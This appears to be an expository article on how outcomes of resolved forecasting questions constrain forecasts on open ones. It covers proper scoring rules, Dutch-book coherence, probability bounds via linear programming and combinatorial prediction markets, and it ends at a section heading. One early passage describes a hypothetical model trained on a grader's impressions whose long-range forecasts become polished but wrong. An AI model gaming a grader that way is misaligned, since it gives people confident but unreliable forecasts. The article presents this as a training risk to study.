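# How outcomes on resolved questions can inform forecasts on unresolved ones through coherence constraints

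## Resolved questions, unresolved questions and coherence

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a yes-or-no question about the world, such as whether inflation will pass 4% next spring. A question is resolved once its answer is known and forecasts can be scored against it. An unresolved question has no known answer yet, and may never have one. Questions about 2050 will stay unresolved for decades, but many are logically or probabilistically linked to questions that resolve within months. Researchers in forecasting and machine learning have begun to ask how much those links let a forecaster learn about later questions from earlier answers.

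The problem is sharpest for AI systems, because developers now train language models directly on outcomes. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, did this with 7,076 questions built from news events. One asked whether official figures for March 2026 would show US consumer prices up at least 4.0% year on year. The model received only information from before a cutoff date, reasoned about it and gave a probability p. A separate resolver, with no access to the forecast, used later news to record the outcome y (1 for yes, 0 for no). The model produced eight answers to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. With −(p − y)² as the reward, the trained model's average squared error on 965 new questions was 0.1648, against 0.1861 for the untrained model. About 28.5% of those questions resolved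 yes, so always answering 0.285 would have given an average squared error of about 0.204.

The questions in that experiment looked only 7 to 90 days ahead. A question about 2050 has no outcome y during training, so the reward can't be computed. Developers can instead reward an answer for how good it looks today, but this is risky. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, imagines a model whose one-month forecasts are excellent because they were rewarded based on outcomes, but whose three-month forecasts are polished and wrong because they were rewarded based on a grader's immediate impression.

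Human forecasters have the same difficulty. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, identify slow feedback and hard-to-find proxies as obstacles to using forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity's survival. The benchmark *ForecastBench* (2024) includes questions with horizons of up to ten years. Until a question taken from a prediction platform resolves, the benchmark scores each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast. This works tolerably near the resolution date, when crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth, but there is much less reason to trust it decades earlier.

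One remedy is to give more weight on long-term questions to people who forecast well on short-term ones. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away for this purpose, since nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on artificial general intelligence itself. It also lists extending such methods to long horizons as an open problem. Track records help us decide how much to trust a person or a model, but links between questions provide more specific information, because the answer to one question can directly change the probability of another.

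### The Brier score and honest probabilities

The squared error in these experiments comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that forecasters would learn to play the scoring system and stop reporting what they expected. The Brier score in its usual modern form is (p − y)², and lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2.)

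Why does this score reward honesty? Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces x. The expected score is

q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x² = q(1 − q) + (x − q)².

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster announces. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only at x = q. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, work through a case with q = 0.6. Announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and announcing 0.65 raises it to 0.2425. If absolute error replaces squared error, announcing 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.48, announcing 0.65 lowers it to 0.47, and announcing 1 gives the minimum, 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper when announcing one's real probability is the uniquely best choice, as it is under the Brier score.

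None of this gives a forecaster feedback on a question without an outcome. What remains available there is a comparison among the forecasts themselves.

### Coherence and arbitrage

A set of forecasts is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Whether a set is coherent depends on how the questions are related. For instance, if one event implies another, the first cannot have a higher probability than the second.

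The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave this condition an equivalent form in terms of betting. Treat each stated probability p as the price, in dollars, of a bet that pays $1 if the event occurs, and let a bettor take either side. An arbitrage, which philosophers call a Dutch book, is a set of such bets that makes a profit whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out de Finetti's theorem for a finite collection of events: the forecasts fit some probability distribution if and only if no arbitrage against them exists.

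In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model, in separate queries, for the probabilities that a stock's return on the next trading day would fall in various ranges, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. The model gave 0.4000 to a small fall (between −1 and 0), 0.3833 to a small rise (between 0 and 1), and 0.8167 to a small move of either kind (between −1 and 1). The first two events cannot happen together and jointly make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833.

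An arbitrageur buys the two cheap parts and sells the expensive whole. With $1 staked on each bet, the profits and losses are as follows.

| Next day's return | Bet on a small fall | Bet on a small rise | Bet against a small move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Small rise | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Anything larger | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

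The total stake is $3, so the guaranteed profit is 0.01113 per dollar staked. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by this ratio. Geometrically, raising the first two forecasts by 0.01113 each and lowering the third by the same amount corrects the sum, and no correction can keep every change smaller than that.

Philosophers have long disputed what a Dutch book proves about a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* collects the objections that the person can decline to bet and that the bets that guarantee a loss would guarantee a gain if the sides were reversed. The dispute matters little for scoring forecasts, because Predd and colleagues reach a parallel result without using bets. They show that, under any proper scoring rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, while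 no coherent set has such an alternative.

In the stock example, the adjustment of 0.01113 produces a rival of this kind. It lowers the summed Brier score of the three forecasts by 3 × 0.01113², or about 0.00037, in every row of the table. Individual forecasts may still get worse. After a large move, the higher probabilities for a small fall and a small rise are both further from the truth, but the lower third forecast improves the score by more than those two worsen it.

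### Coherence without accuracy

Before the market opened, anyone who understood how the three events were related could have made the correction that guaranteed this saving, even without knowing anything about the stock. Coherence alone provides no information about outcomes, so the size of the saving doesn't indicate which row of the table came true.

The reason lies in the shape of the coherent set, which contains every vector of forecasts that is coherent given the links. Predd and colleagues describe it as the set of all weighted averages of the combinations of answers that the links allow, with each combination written as a string of zeros and ones. For the three stock events, the permitted strings are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), and the coherent set is the triangle with those corners. Each corner is a forecast made with total certainty. All three are coherent, but one will turn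 out perfectly right and the other two badly wrong, and the triangle gives no way to tell which.

Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster assigns probability 1 to everything that is true in the imagined world and 0 to everything else, so no arbitrageur can find a sure profit. A bettor who expects a more ordinary day would do very well against this forecaster, but that bet depends on an opinion about stocks. Andrews also notes that a model can be well calibrated on many events and still be incoherent.

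Partial checks are even easier to satisfy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models against ten rules of probability and observed that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass three of them, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. A wider set of questions would reveal the inconsistency. If P has probability 0.5, and Q has probability 0.5 given P, then the probability of both must be 0.25, not 0.5. They also built a system that repaired a model's answers by arbitraging them against each other. The answers became more consistent on the rules used in the repair, but not reliably more accurate.

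In both studies, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to general ability, since better models do better at both. The correlation may help someone choose among models, but it does not make a coherence check a source of facts. Because the check needs no outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could run it on forecasts of returns ten years ahead, but it also cannot distinguish a sound ten-year forecast from one that is coherent but unfounded.

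Outcome information has to enter somewhere else, through questions that resolve. The links then determine which combinations of forecasts remain possible.

### An early question, a late question and two kinds of propagation

Take an early question S and a late question L. S might ask whether a fusion plant will deliver electricity to a public grid before 2030, and L whether fusion will supply a tenth of some country's electricity in 2050. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities, chosen for easy arithmetic:

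- P(S) = 0.3
- P(L given S) = 0.6
- P(L given not S) = 0.1

The last two are conditional forecasts, each the probability of one event given that another occurs or fails to occur. Together the three numbers fix the probability of L:

P(L) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25.

This identity is one of the ten rules in the tests by Paleka and colleagues, where it is called ExpEvidence. A forecaster who gave the same three numbers but put L at 0.40 would be incoherent. A different forecaster could give 0.9 for S, 0.9 for L given S and 0.5 for L given not S, arrive at 0.86 for L, and be as coherent as the first forecaster. Their scores on S will differ when it resolves in 2030. If no plant has delivered power, the first forecaster will have a Brier score of 0.09 on S, and the one who gave it 0.9 will have a score of 0.81.

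People who say that information then "propagates" from S to the forecast for L can mean either of two processes, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The first is a change of belief. When S resolves, the forecaster replaces P(L) with the conditional forecast that matches the answer, which is 0.6 if S happened and 0.1 if it did not. Philosophers call this conditionalization. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) defines it as the norm that an agent ought to plan to update on new evidence by conditioning on it, and credits the philosopher David Lewis with a betting argument for it. The outcome of S does not test the conditional forecasts, which the forecaster had already made. If 0.6 was a poor estimate of how much an early fusion plant matters, the move from 0.25 to 0.6 is coherent but produces a poor forecast.

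The second process, training pressure, changes the forecaster. Errors on resolved questions alter the internal settings a model uses to answer all questions, including unresolved ones, so the changes may also affect L. Developers can encourage this spillover with a consistency loss, a training penalty that grows with the size of coherence violations between linked forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the Brier score only to questions with recorded outcomes, while its consistency penalty also covered related questions without them.

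Training on resolved questions can change the forecast for L while S is still open. Suppose the forecaster gave 0.3 to each of a hundred earlier questions much like S, and sixty of them resolved yes. Training on the Brier score will push its answers to such questions up towards 0.6, and its answer to S is likely to rise with them. If P(S) rises to 0.6 and the two conditional forecasts stay the same, coherence requires P(L) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40. The forecaster could instead leave P(L) at 0.25 and cut P(L given S) from 0.6 to 0.35, since 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.25. Both responses are coherent and fit the resolved outcomes equally well.

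## What a settled answer implies for an open one

Resolving an early question S rules out every combination of answers that includes the other answer to S. Depending on how S is linked to a later question L, the remaining combinations may settle L, limit its probability, or leave it unconstrained.

### From negation to conditional forecasts

Yuan and colleagues used three kinds of link between events: complements, where one event is the negation of the other; partitions, where exactly one of several events must happen; and nested chains, where each event implies the next. Paleka and colleagues tested ten rules, which also cover "and", "or" and conditional forecasts. In the table, T stands for any third question.

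| Link | If S resolves yes | If S resolves no |
|---|---|---|
| Negation: L is the opposite of S | L is false | L is true |
| Partition: exactly one of S, L and T happens | L is false | L and T must add up to 1 |
| Implication: S guarantees L | L is true | L can have any probability |
| Implication: L requires S | L can have any probability | L is false |
| Conjunction: L means "S and T" | L becomes the same question as T | L is false |
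| Disjunction: L means "S or T" | L is true | L becomes the same question as T |
| Conditional forecasts | L moves to P(L given S) | L moves to P(L given not S) |

Negation is the strongest link, but it can't inform a forecast on a question that is still open after S resolves, because the exact opposite of S resolves at the same moment. Implication can link S to a question that resolves decades later, most simply when the two differ only in their deadlines. In the running example, S is whether a fusion plant will deliver electricity to a public grid before 2030. If T is whether one will do so by the end of 2050, a yes on S guarantees a yes on T.

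Suppose the forecaster who gave S a probability of 0.3 gives T 0.5. If S resolves yes, T also resolves yes, two decades early, and the 0.5 immediately gets a Brier score of 0.25. But questions like T can only resolve yes before their deadlines, so a model trained only on these early resolutions would learn to answer 1.

If S resolves no, logic alone allows T any probability from 0 to 1, but the earlier forecasts are more informative. The 0.5 for T consisted of 0.3 for a plant before 2030 and 0.2 for a later one. A no rules out the first part, and conditionalization rescales the second to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. If the forecaster had given T 0.9, with the same 0.3 for an early plant, a no would have lowered T only to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.857. The size of the drop therefore depends on how much of T's probability the forecaster had placed on an early plant.

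The same is true of election margins. A candidate who wins by at least 5% has also won by at least 1%, but one who doesn't win by 5% may have won by 3% or lost. Yuan and colleagues note that the outcomes of some of their machine-generated questions follow from known outcomes in this way, but they didn't use the inferred outcomes for scoring.

A partition constrains forecasts much as an implication does. Suppose a forecaster divides the possible dates of the first fusion plant into before 2030 (probability 0.3), 2030 to 2050 (0.2), and later or never (0.5). If the plant arrives before 2030, the other two probabilities become 0. If it doesn't, they must add up to 1, which many pairs of numbers do. Conditionalization keeps their old ratio of two to five, which gives about 0.286 and 0.714.

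### The lowest and highest coherent probability

Real questions often have several links at once, and a general method can combine them. In 1854, George Boole asked what values the probability of one statement can take, given the probabilities of others. The logician Theodore Hailperin later recast this problem as a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. Several researchers rediscovered the problem independently, according to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), before *Probabilistic Logic* (Nilsson, 1986) introduced it to researchers in artificial intelligence.

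The method starts by listing the possible worlds, meaning the combinations of answers that the links allow. Each world gets an unknown weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. A forecast of 0.3 for S requires the weights of the worlds in which S is true to add up to 0.3. Under these constraints, the program finds the smallest and largest total weight of the worlds in which L is true.

S and T are as before, and L is the question from the running example of whether fusion will supply a tenth of some country's electricity in 2050. A yes to L requires a yes to T, because fusion can't supply electricity without a plant. Together, this implication and the one between S and T rule out three of the eight possible combinations of answers to the three yes-or-no questions.

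| World | S: plant before 2030 | T: plant by end of 2050 | L: a tenth of a country's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | yes | yes | yes |
| b | yes | yes | no |
| c | no | yes | yes |
| d | no | yes | no |
| e | no | no | no |

Writing each world's letter for its weight, the forecasts for S and T give

a + b = 0.3 and a + b + c + d = 0.5,

so c + d = 0.2 and e = 0.5. The probability of L is a + c. Its smallest value is 0, when all the weight goes to b, d and e. Its largest is 0.5, when b and d are empty. Nilsson warns that this is the normal result: forecasts for some statements usually confine another statement to a range, and seldom fix it.

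Conditional forecasts narrow the range. If the forecaster puts L given S at 0.6, then a must be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and L lies between 0.18 and 0.38. If the forecaster also puts L given not S at 0.1, then c is 0.07 and L is exactly 0.25, as before. The question about T matters here too. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, derive the best possible bounds from P(S) and P(L given S) alone:

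P(S) × P(L given S) ≤ P(L) ≤ 1 − P(S) × (1 − P(L given S)).

With 0.3 and 0.6, these run from 0.18 to 0.88. Adding the forecast for T lowers the ceiling from 0.88 to 0.38.

Suppose the forecaster has given probabilities only for S and T, and S then resolves. If the answer is no, worlds a and b are ruled out and the remaining weights must be divided by 0.7. The probability of L is now between 0 and 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286. If the answer is yes, only a and b remain, in unknown proportions, so the probability of L can be anything from 0 to 1. A yes therefore widens the range, which previously ended at 0.5, because that upper limit came entirely from doubt about whether there would be any plant by 2050.

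Resolving a question replaces the equation that set S to 0.3 with one that sets it to 1, so forecasts that were incoherent before may be coherent afterwards. This is consistent with Nilsson's observation that adding constraints can only shrink the set of coherent forecasts, because a resolution replaces a constraint rather than adding one. A prediction market can build the same recalculation into its prices.

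Forecasters who want a single number can add a rule for choosing one. Nilsson describes one such rule, maximum entropy, which spreads the weights as evenly as the constraints allow. Given only the forecasts for S and T, it sets a and b to 0.15 each and c and d to 0.1 each, so L is 0.25. This happens to match the forecaster's own figure until S resolves. A yes would then take L to 0.5 and a no to about 0.143, where the forecaster would go to 0.6 or 0.1. The maximum-entropy figures are not based on any evidence about how an early plant would affect the spread of fusion.

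### The conditional forecast behind the update

The forecaster's own 0.6 for L given S needs the same scrutiny, because nobody has scored it yet when S resolves yes and the forecast for L rises from 0.25 to 0.6.

A second forecaster also gives S 0.3 and L 0.25, but thinks an early plant would make no difference and so gives L 0.25 whether or not S resolves yes. Until 2030 the two forecasters agree on both questions. If S resolves yes, both get a Brier score of 0.49 on it, but the first now gives L 0.6 while the second still gives it 0.25. Both updated coherently, and nothing that has happened so far favors either of them.

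News can also change S before the question resolves. If construction reports raise S to 0.9 and the two conditional forecasts don't change, L rises to 0.55. This step assumes, as Nilsson states, that the reports affect L only through S.

The 0.6 can be scored only if S happens, and then only when L resolves in 2050. Hansen and colleagues recount that de Finetti treated a conditional forecast as a bet that is won, lost or cancelled. A bet on L given S wins if both happen, loses if S happens without L, and is cancelled if S doesn't happen. Paleka and colleagues allow for the same three results by letting a conditional question resolve to "None". If no plant delivers power before 2030, the 0.1 is scored instead, so at most one of the two conditional forecasts will ever be scored.

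Andrews and Sarkar asked a model some long-range questions of this form, about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, given that the stock was still listed. If the company has left the exchange by then, the forecast has no outcome. With their coherence check, they still found average guaranteed profits of 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077 per dollar staked at two, five and ten years.

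Cancelled bets also weaken the incentive to get the number right. If a forecaster's real estimate is 0.6 but they announce 0.7, the expected Brier penalty for the difference is 0.01 when S is certain to happen, but only 0.003 when S has a probability of 0.3.

Asking about "S and L" together doesn't test the 0.6 any earlier, even though that question resolves no as soon as S does. Coherence requires a forecast of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the joint question, which gets a Brier score of 0.0324 if the answer is no. A forecaster with 0.6 for S and 0.3 for L given S also arrives at 0.18 and gets the same score, so the score can't be used to tell a good conditional forecast from a bad one. If S resolves yes, the joint question stays open until L resolves.

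Repeated cases are more useful. Many pairs of questions resolve quickly, such as whether a bill will pass a committee and whether it will then become law within a year. Suppose a forecaster gave the second step a probability of 0.6 in 100 cases where the first step happened, and the second followed in only 40. The average Brier score would be 0.28, against 0.24 for a forecaster who always said 0.4. That is direct evidence that these conditional forecasts were too high. Whether it also counts against the 0.6 for fusion depends on how much fusion resembles the scored cases, which is another judgment the outcomes don't settle.

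### How uncertainty adds up along a deduction

A strict implication avoids this dependence on judgment because it fixes P(L given S) at 1. But most interesting conclusions need several premises, each of which may be uncertain. Adams and Levine's *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) defines the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. In a valid deduction, the uncertainty of the conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes.

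Suppose L follows from ten premises together, each with a probability of 0.95. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so L must have a probability of at least 0.5. If the deduction needs every premise, these probabilities guarantee no higher minimum. For example, among 100 equally likely worlds, each premise could be false in a different five. Some premise would then be false in 50 worlds, and L could be false in all of them. With twenty such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero.

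If the ten premises were independent, all of them would hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. Adams and Levine leave independence out because it is an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from logic. They call a valid argument "deceptively deductive" if we can trust its conclusion only when errors in the premises are independent.

Linear programming gives the same lower bound. *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization* works through an example in which A has probability 0.9, "A implies B" has 0.8 and "B implies C" has 0.4. Here "A implies B" means only that A doesn't occur without B. A, B and C can each be true or false, which makes eight possible worlds, and across these the probability of C must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The premises' uncertainties are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and subtracting their sum of 0.9 from 1 also gives the lower bound of 0.1.

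Resolved questions can raise the floor one premise at a time. If one of the ten premises resolves yes and the forecaster keeps the other nine at 0.95, the guarantee for L rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If a premise resolves no, the deduction guarantees nothing about L. L may still be true for some other reason. (The way training signals fade along a chain of questions is a separate matter.)

Uncertainty in the premises matters less when the conclusion would still hold if some of them were false. Adams and Levine imagine a survey with 1,000 premises of the form "this person is a Democrat", each with an uncertainty of 0.02. These uncertainties add up to 20, so the premises don't guarantee any probability above zero that all 1,000 people are Democrats. But the probability that more than 900 are Democrats is at least 0.8, even without independence, because that conclusion is true even if up to 99 premises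 are false.

Their refined bound gives less weight to premises that the conclusion can be derived without. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example derives "p and (q or r)" from premises p, q, r and s, with uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11. Simply adding these bounds the conclusion's uncertainty at 9/11. But s plays no part in the deduction, so its weight is zero, and q and r can replace each other, so each has a weight of one half, which lowers the bound to 3/11.

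A deduction guarantees a lower probability for its conclusion when the forecaster is only roughly coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) adds an allowance for error at every step. If a chain starts from one premise at 0.95 and takes nine steps, each using one further premise at 0.95, perfect coherence guarantees the conclusion a probability of at least 0.5. If each step may also violate coherence by 0.01, the guarantee falls to 0.41. If a forecaster gives the conclusion a probability below the floor implied by the forecasts for the premises, a bettor can buy the underpriced conclusion, bet against the premises and make a certain profit.

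### Why nobody checks everything

These examples had at most a few possible worlds. Twenty yes-or-no questions with no links between them have more than a million, and each further such question doubles the number. In 1986 Nilsson judged the direct method impractical at around a dozen statements. By 1999 Hansen and colleagues had reported solving problems with several hundred statements, using algorithms that add worlds to the calculation only as needed.

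Such shortcuts are possible because a coherent set of forecasts needs few worlds. *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) shows that if m forecasts are coherent, some distribution with weight on at most m + 1 worlds produces them. Finding those worlds is difficult, however. The paper also proves that deciding whether a set of forecasts is coherent is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for many other problems for which nobody has found one.

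Their proof turns a map-coloring problem into a set of forecasts. The problem is whether three colors can be assigned to a network's nodes so that no two connected nodes match. Each node gets three statements, one saying it is red, one green and one blue, and each statement has a probability of 1/3. The rules that no node has two colors and that no connected nodes share one have probability 1. If a valid coloring exists, rotating its colors gives three worlds that, when equally likely, produce all these forecasts. If none exists, the forecasts are incoherent, because they require every node to have a color and no possible world can do that within the rules. Anyone who could always check coherence quickly could therefore solve every such coloring problem quickly.

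Every rule in that construction involves only two statements, so the problem can be hard even when the links are simple. Replacing the links with conditional forecasts doesn't make it easier. The structure of the whole network does matter. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that a fast method exists when each link joins two questions and the links form no loops.

The usual compromise is to check small groups of questions. Dragonevskiy points out that for any fixed group size, the work grows only polynomially with the number of questions. But these checks can miss large contradictions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three companies a probability of 0.5 of building the first fusion plant, and only one can be first. The probabilities for any two companies add up to 1, so every check on a pair passes, but the probabilities for all three add up to 1.5. Someone who sold a contract on each company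 for 50 cents, paying $1 if that company was first, would collect $1.50 and pay out at most $1, for a profit of at least 50 cents.

Earlier systems had the same weakness. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* (2013) describes how bounds computed from one logical clause at a time are too wide and allow inconsistent values. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (2018) similarly argues that linear programs with only a few chosen inequalities run fast but lose most of the logic's power to draw conclusions. Tighter approximations exist for some special problems. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) studies programs that combine the exponentially many weights into far fewer quantities, and obtains strictly better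 bounds for two of the three existing schemes it examines.

Language models make errors that narrower checks would miss. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about the next-day returns of two stocks, first separately and then jointly. Adding the joint questions to the check raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.00244 per dollar staked. Some of this rise could come simply from asking more questions, because their measure can never fall when questions are added. So they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the events were linked. Incoherence was higher in the more tightly linked sets, by 0.00097 for questions about two stocks and by 0.0021 for questions about two days.

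## Prediction markets that carry settled results to open bets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract's price can serve as a probability forecast. Most markets price each question on its own. At a racetrack, for example, a bet on a horse to win doesn't directly affect its odds of finishing in the top two, although logically it should (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008, *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*). A combinatorial prediction market takes bets on many linked events and their combinations, and its operator tries to keep all the prices coherent.

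Yahoo ran such a market on the 2010 US college basketball tournament, in which 64 teams played 63 games. Those games had 2⁶³ possible combinations of results, or about 9 quintillion. With so many possible bets, most traders would never find someone to take the other side. An automated market maker is a program that solves this problem by quoting a price for every bet and trading with anyone.

### Prices from a cost function

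The market maker counts the contracts it has sold on each outcome, q₁ to qₙ, and a cost function C converts these counts into dollars. A trader whose purchase changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of an outcome is the rate at which C rises as the market maker sells more contracts on it. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule uses

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)),

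which gives outcome i the price e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)). These prices always add up to 1. The constant b determines how many contracts it takes to move them.

Suppose b is 100 and a yes-or-no question stands at 0.50. A trader who believes the probability is 0.60 can buy 40.55 "yes" contracts for $22.31, which moves the price to 0.60. The trader gains $18.23 if the answer is yes, which is 100 × ln(0.6/0.5), and loses $22.31 if it is no, which is 100 × ln(0.4/0.5) with the sign dropped. The trader therefore earns 100 times the improvement in the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer. Like the Brier score, this score is proper, so a trader who considers only the present trade does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

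The operator pays for these improvements, but its total loss can't exceed b ln n if all n outcomes start equally likely. That limit is $69.31 for this question, and only about $4,367 for a market with 2⁶³ outcomes and the same b.

### Two teams and two separate markets

*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (Kroer, Dudík and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem of linked bets with two teams from the tournament, Duke and Cornell. Each could win from zero to six games, which makes 49 combinations. But they would meet in the fifth round if both got that far, so they could not both win five or more games, which rules out four of the combinations.

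Suppose each team has its own logarithmic market with b = 100. "Duke wins at least five games" is priced at 0.50, and the same bet on Cornell is priced at 0.30. A trader then buys Duke contracts until their price reaches 0.80. Cornell's price stays at 0.30, so the two prices add up to 1.10. This allows an arbitrage because the two events can't both happen.

A result can cause the same problem. If Duke wins its fifth game, the Duke bet pays $1 and Cornell can no longer reach five wins, but the price in Cornell's separate market is still 0.30.

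### From settled games to coherent prices

The market maker that Kroer and colleagues designed deals with results and incoherent prices in four steps.

1. It records the results of finished games and sets the prices of bets on them to 0 or 1. The logarithmic formula can't produce exactly 0 or 1 from a finite number of contracts, so the market maker switches to a cost function that covers only the remaining outcomes. Within a single market, the surviving prices keep their old proportions, as in conditionalization.
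2. It looks for other bets that these results have decided. For each open bet and each possible answer, an integer program searches for a complete set of tournament results that agrees with the finished games and gives the bet that answer.
3. If no such set exists, it fixes the bet at the opposite answer.
4. It moves the remaining prices to the nearest point in the coherent set.

An integer program is a linear program, like those used for probability bounds, except that its unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown is 1 if its bet wins and 0 if it loses. Three constraints completely describe the Duke and Cornell markets: Duke has exactly one number of wins, Cornell has exactly one, and at most one of them has five or six wins. The program therefore doesn't have to list the possible combinations. Each complete set of results it finds also gives a possible outcome for every other bet,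 which saves many further searches.

The fourth step uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which gives the design its name, the Frank-Wolfe market maker. The algorithm starts with the few complete sets of results found in the second step and calculates the weighted average of them that is closest to the current prices. The integer program then finds another possible set of results that would bring the average closer, and the algorithm adds it and repeats the calculation. It can stop once its trade guarantees a chosen share of the available arbitrage profit. If a new order interrupts it early, the prices don't change.

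### Why the nearest coherent prices are the best arbitrage

"Nearest" depends on the market's cost function. The Bregman projection of a set of prices is the coherent point with the smallest divergence from them. A point's divergence is the most a trader who believed its probabilities could expect to earn by trading at the current prices. Under the logarithmic rule with b = 1, it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of μ ln(μ/p) over all outcomes, where p is the current price and μ the new one.

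The projection lowers Duke's price from 0.80 to 0.753 and Cornell's from 0.30 to 0.247. An arbitrageur moves the prices to these values by selling 26.95 contracts on each team for a total of $28.30. At most one team can win five games, so the arbitrageur pays out at most $26.95 and keeps at least $1.35. Selling only 10 contracts on each team guarantees $0.81. Selling 50 guarantees $0.36, because each sale lowers the price of the next.

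Kroer and colleagues prove that no trade guarantees a larger profit than the projection, which moves prices to the nearest coherent point. A trade's guaranteed profit can't exceed its expected profit under any coherent set of probabilities. Under the probabilities at the nearest coherent point, the largest expected profit is the divergence between that point and the current prices, so no trade can guarantee more. Moving prices to that point earns at least this amount in every outcome. If some outcome paid less, shifting the prices slightly towards that outcome would reduce the divergence further, and the point wouldn't have been the nearest.

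The market maker carries out this trade itself, so the profit reduces its own possible loss. Traders can no longer profit from spotting inconsistent prices, so they have to know something about basketball. The new prices also have a better total logarithmic score in every possible outcome, in line with the result of Predd and colleagues.

### The 2010 tournament replayed

To test the design, Kroer and colleagues replayed 63,689 of the 93,036 bets placed in Yahoo's market. About 17% of them compared teams or groups of teams, such as a bet that Duke would win more games than Cornell. The researchers turned each bet into an order with a fixed budget and a randomly drawn price limit, so the original traders couldn't respond to the new prices. They had no record of when games ended, so they settled each one 100 minutes after it started, although they believed even the shortest games lasted about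 120 minutes.

They compared three market makers. The first ran separate logarithmic markets. The second added a set of linear constraints, which are quick to check but miss some incoherence. The third, the Frank-Wolfe market maker, used the same constraints and added the search for decided bets and the projection. They scored each by average log-likelihood, which is the logarithmic score of the prices, where 0 is perfect and all other scores are negative. The table shows the third market maker's median improvement over the second.

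| Part of the tournament | All questions in the market | Bets that traders bought |
|---|---|---|
| Whole replay | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| Without the first 16 games | 12.4% | 5.6% |
| After the first completed projection | 38% | 9% |

The first two rows cover five budget levels, and the last covers only one. A 38% improvement would raise an average from −0.50 to −0.31. The size of traders' budgets also affected both market makers with constraints much less than it affected the separate markets, because linked prices can correct a bad bet.

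The advantage grew as games finished because each result reduced the number of possible outcomes. The researchers allowed 30 minutes for each projection, and none finished in time until 45 games had settled. By then only 18 games remained, with 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations. The search for decided bets was fast even before any games had settled, and it sometimes gave the third market maker a small advantage before the first projection. The replay took about five hours to cover trades that had originally spanned 22 days, so a real operator could allow more time per projection. But Chen and colleagues proved that exact logarithmic pricing is #P-hard even for some very simple kinds of bet, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the valid colorings in the map-coloring problem.

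It's unclear how much of the 38% improvement reflects better forecasts of games still to be played, because the averages include bets that had already settled, and the third market maker also fixed decided bets that the second might have left slightly mispriced. The smaller gain on bets that people bought suggests that much of the improvement came in parts of the market with little trading, where there were fewer traders to correct prices.

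### Moving bets that a result does not decide

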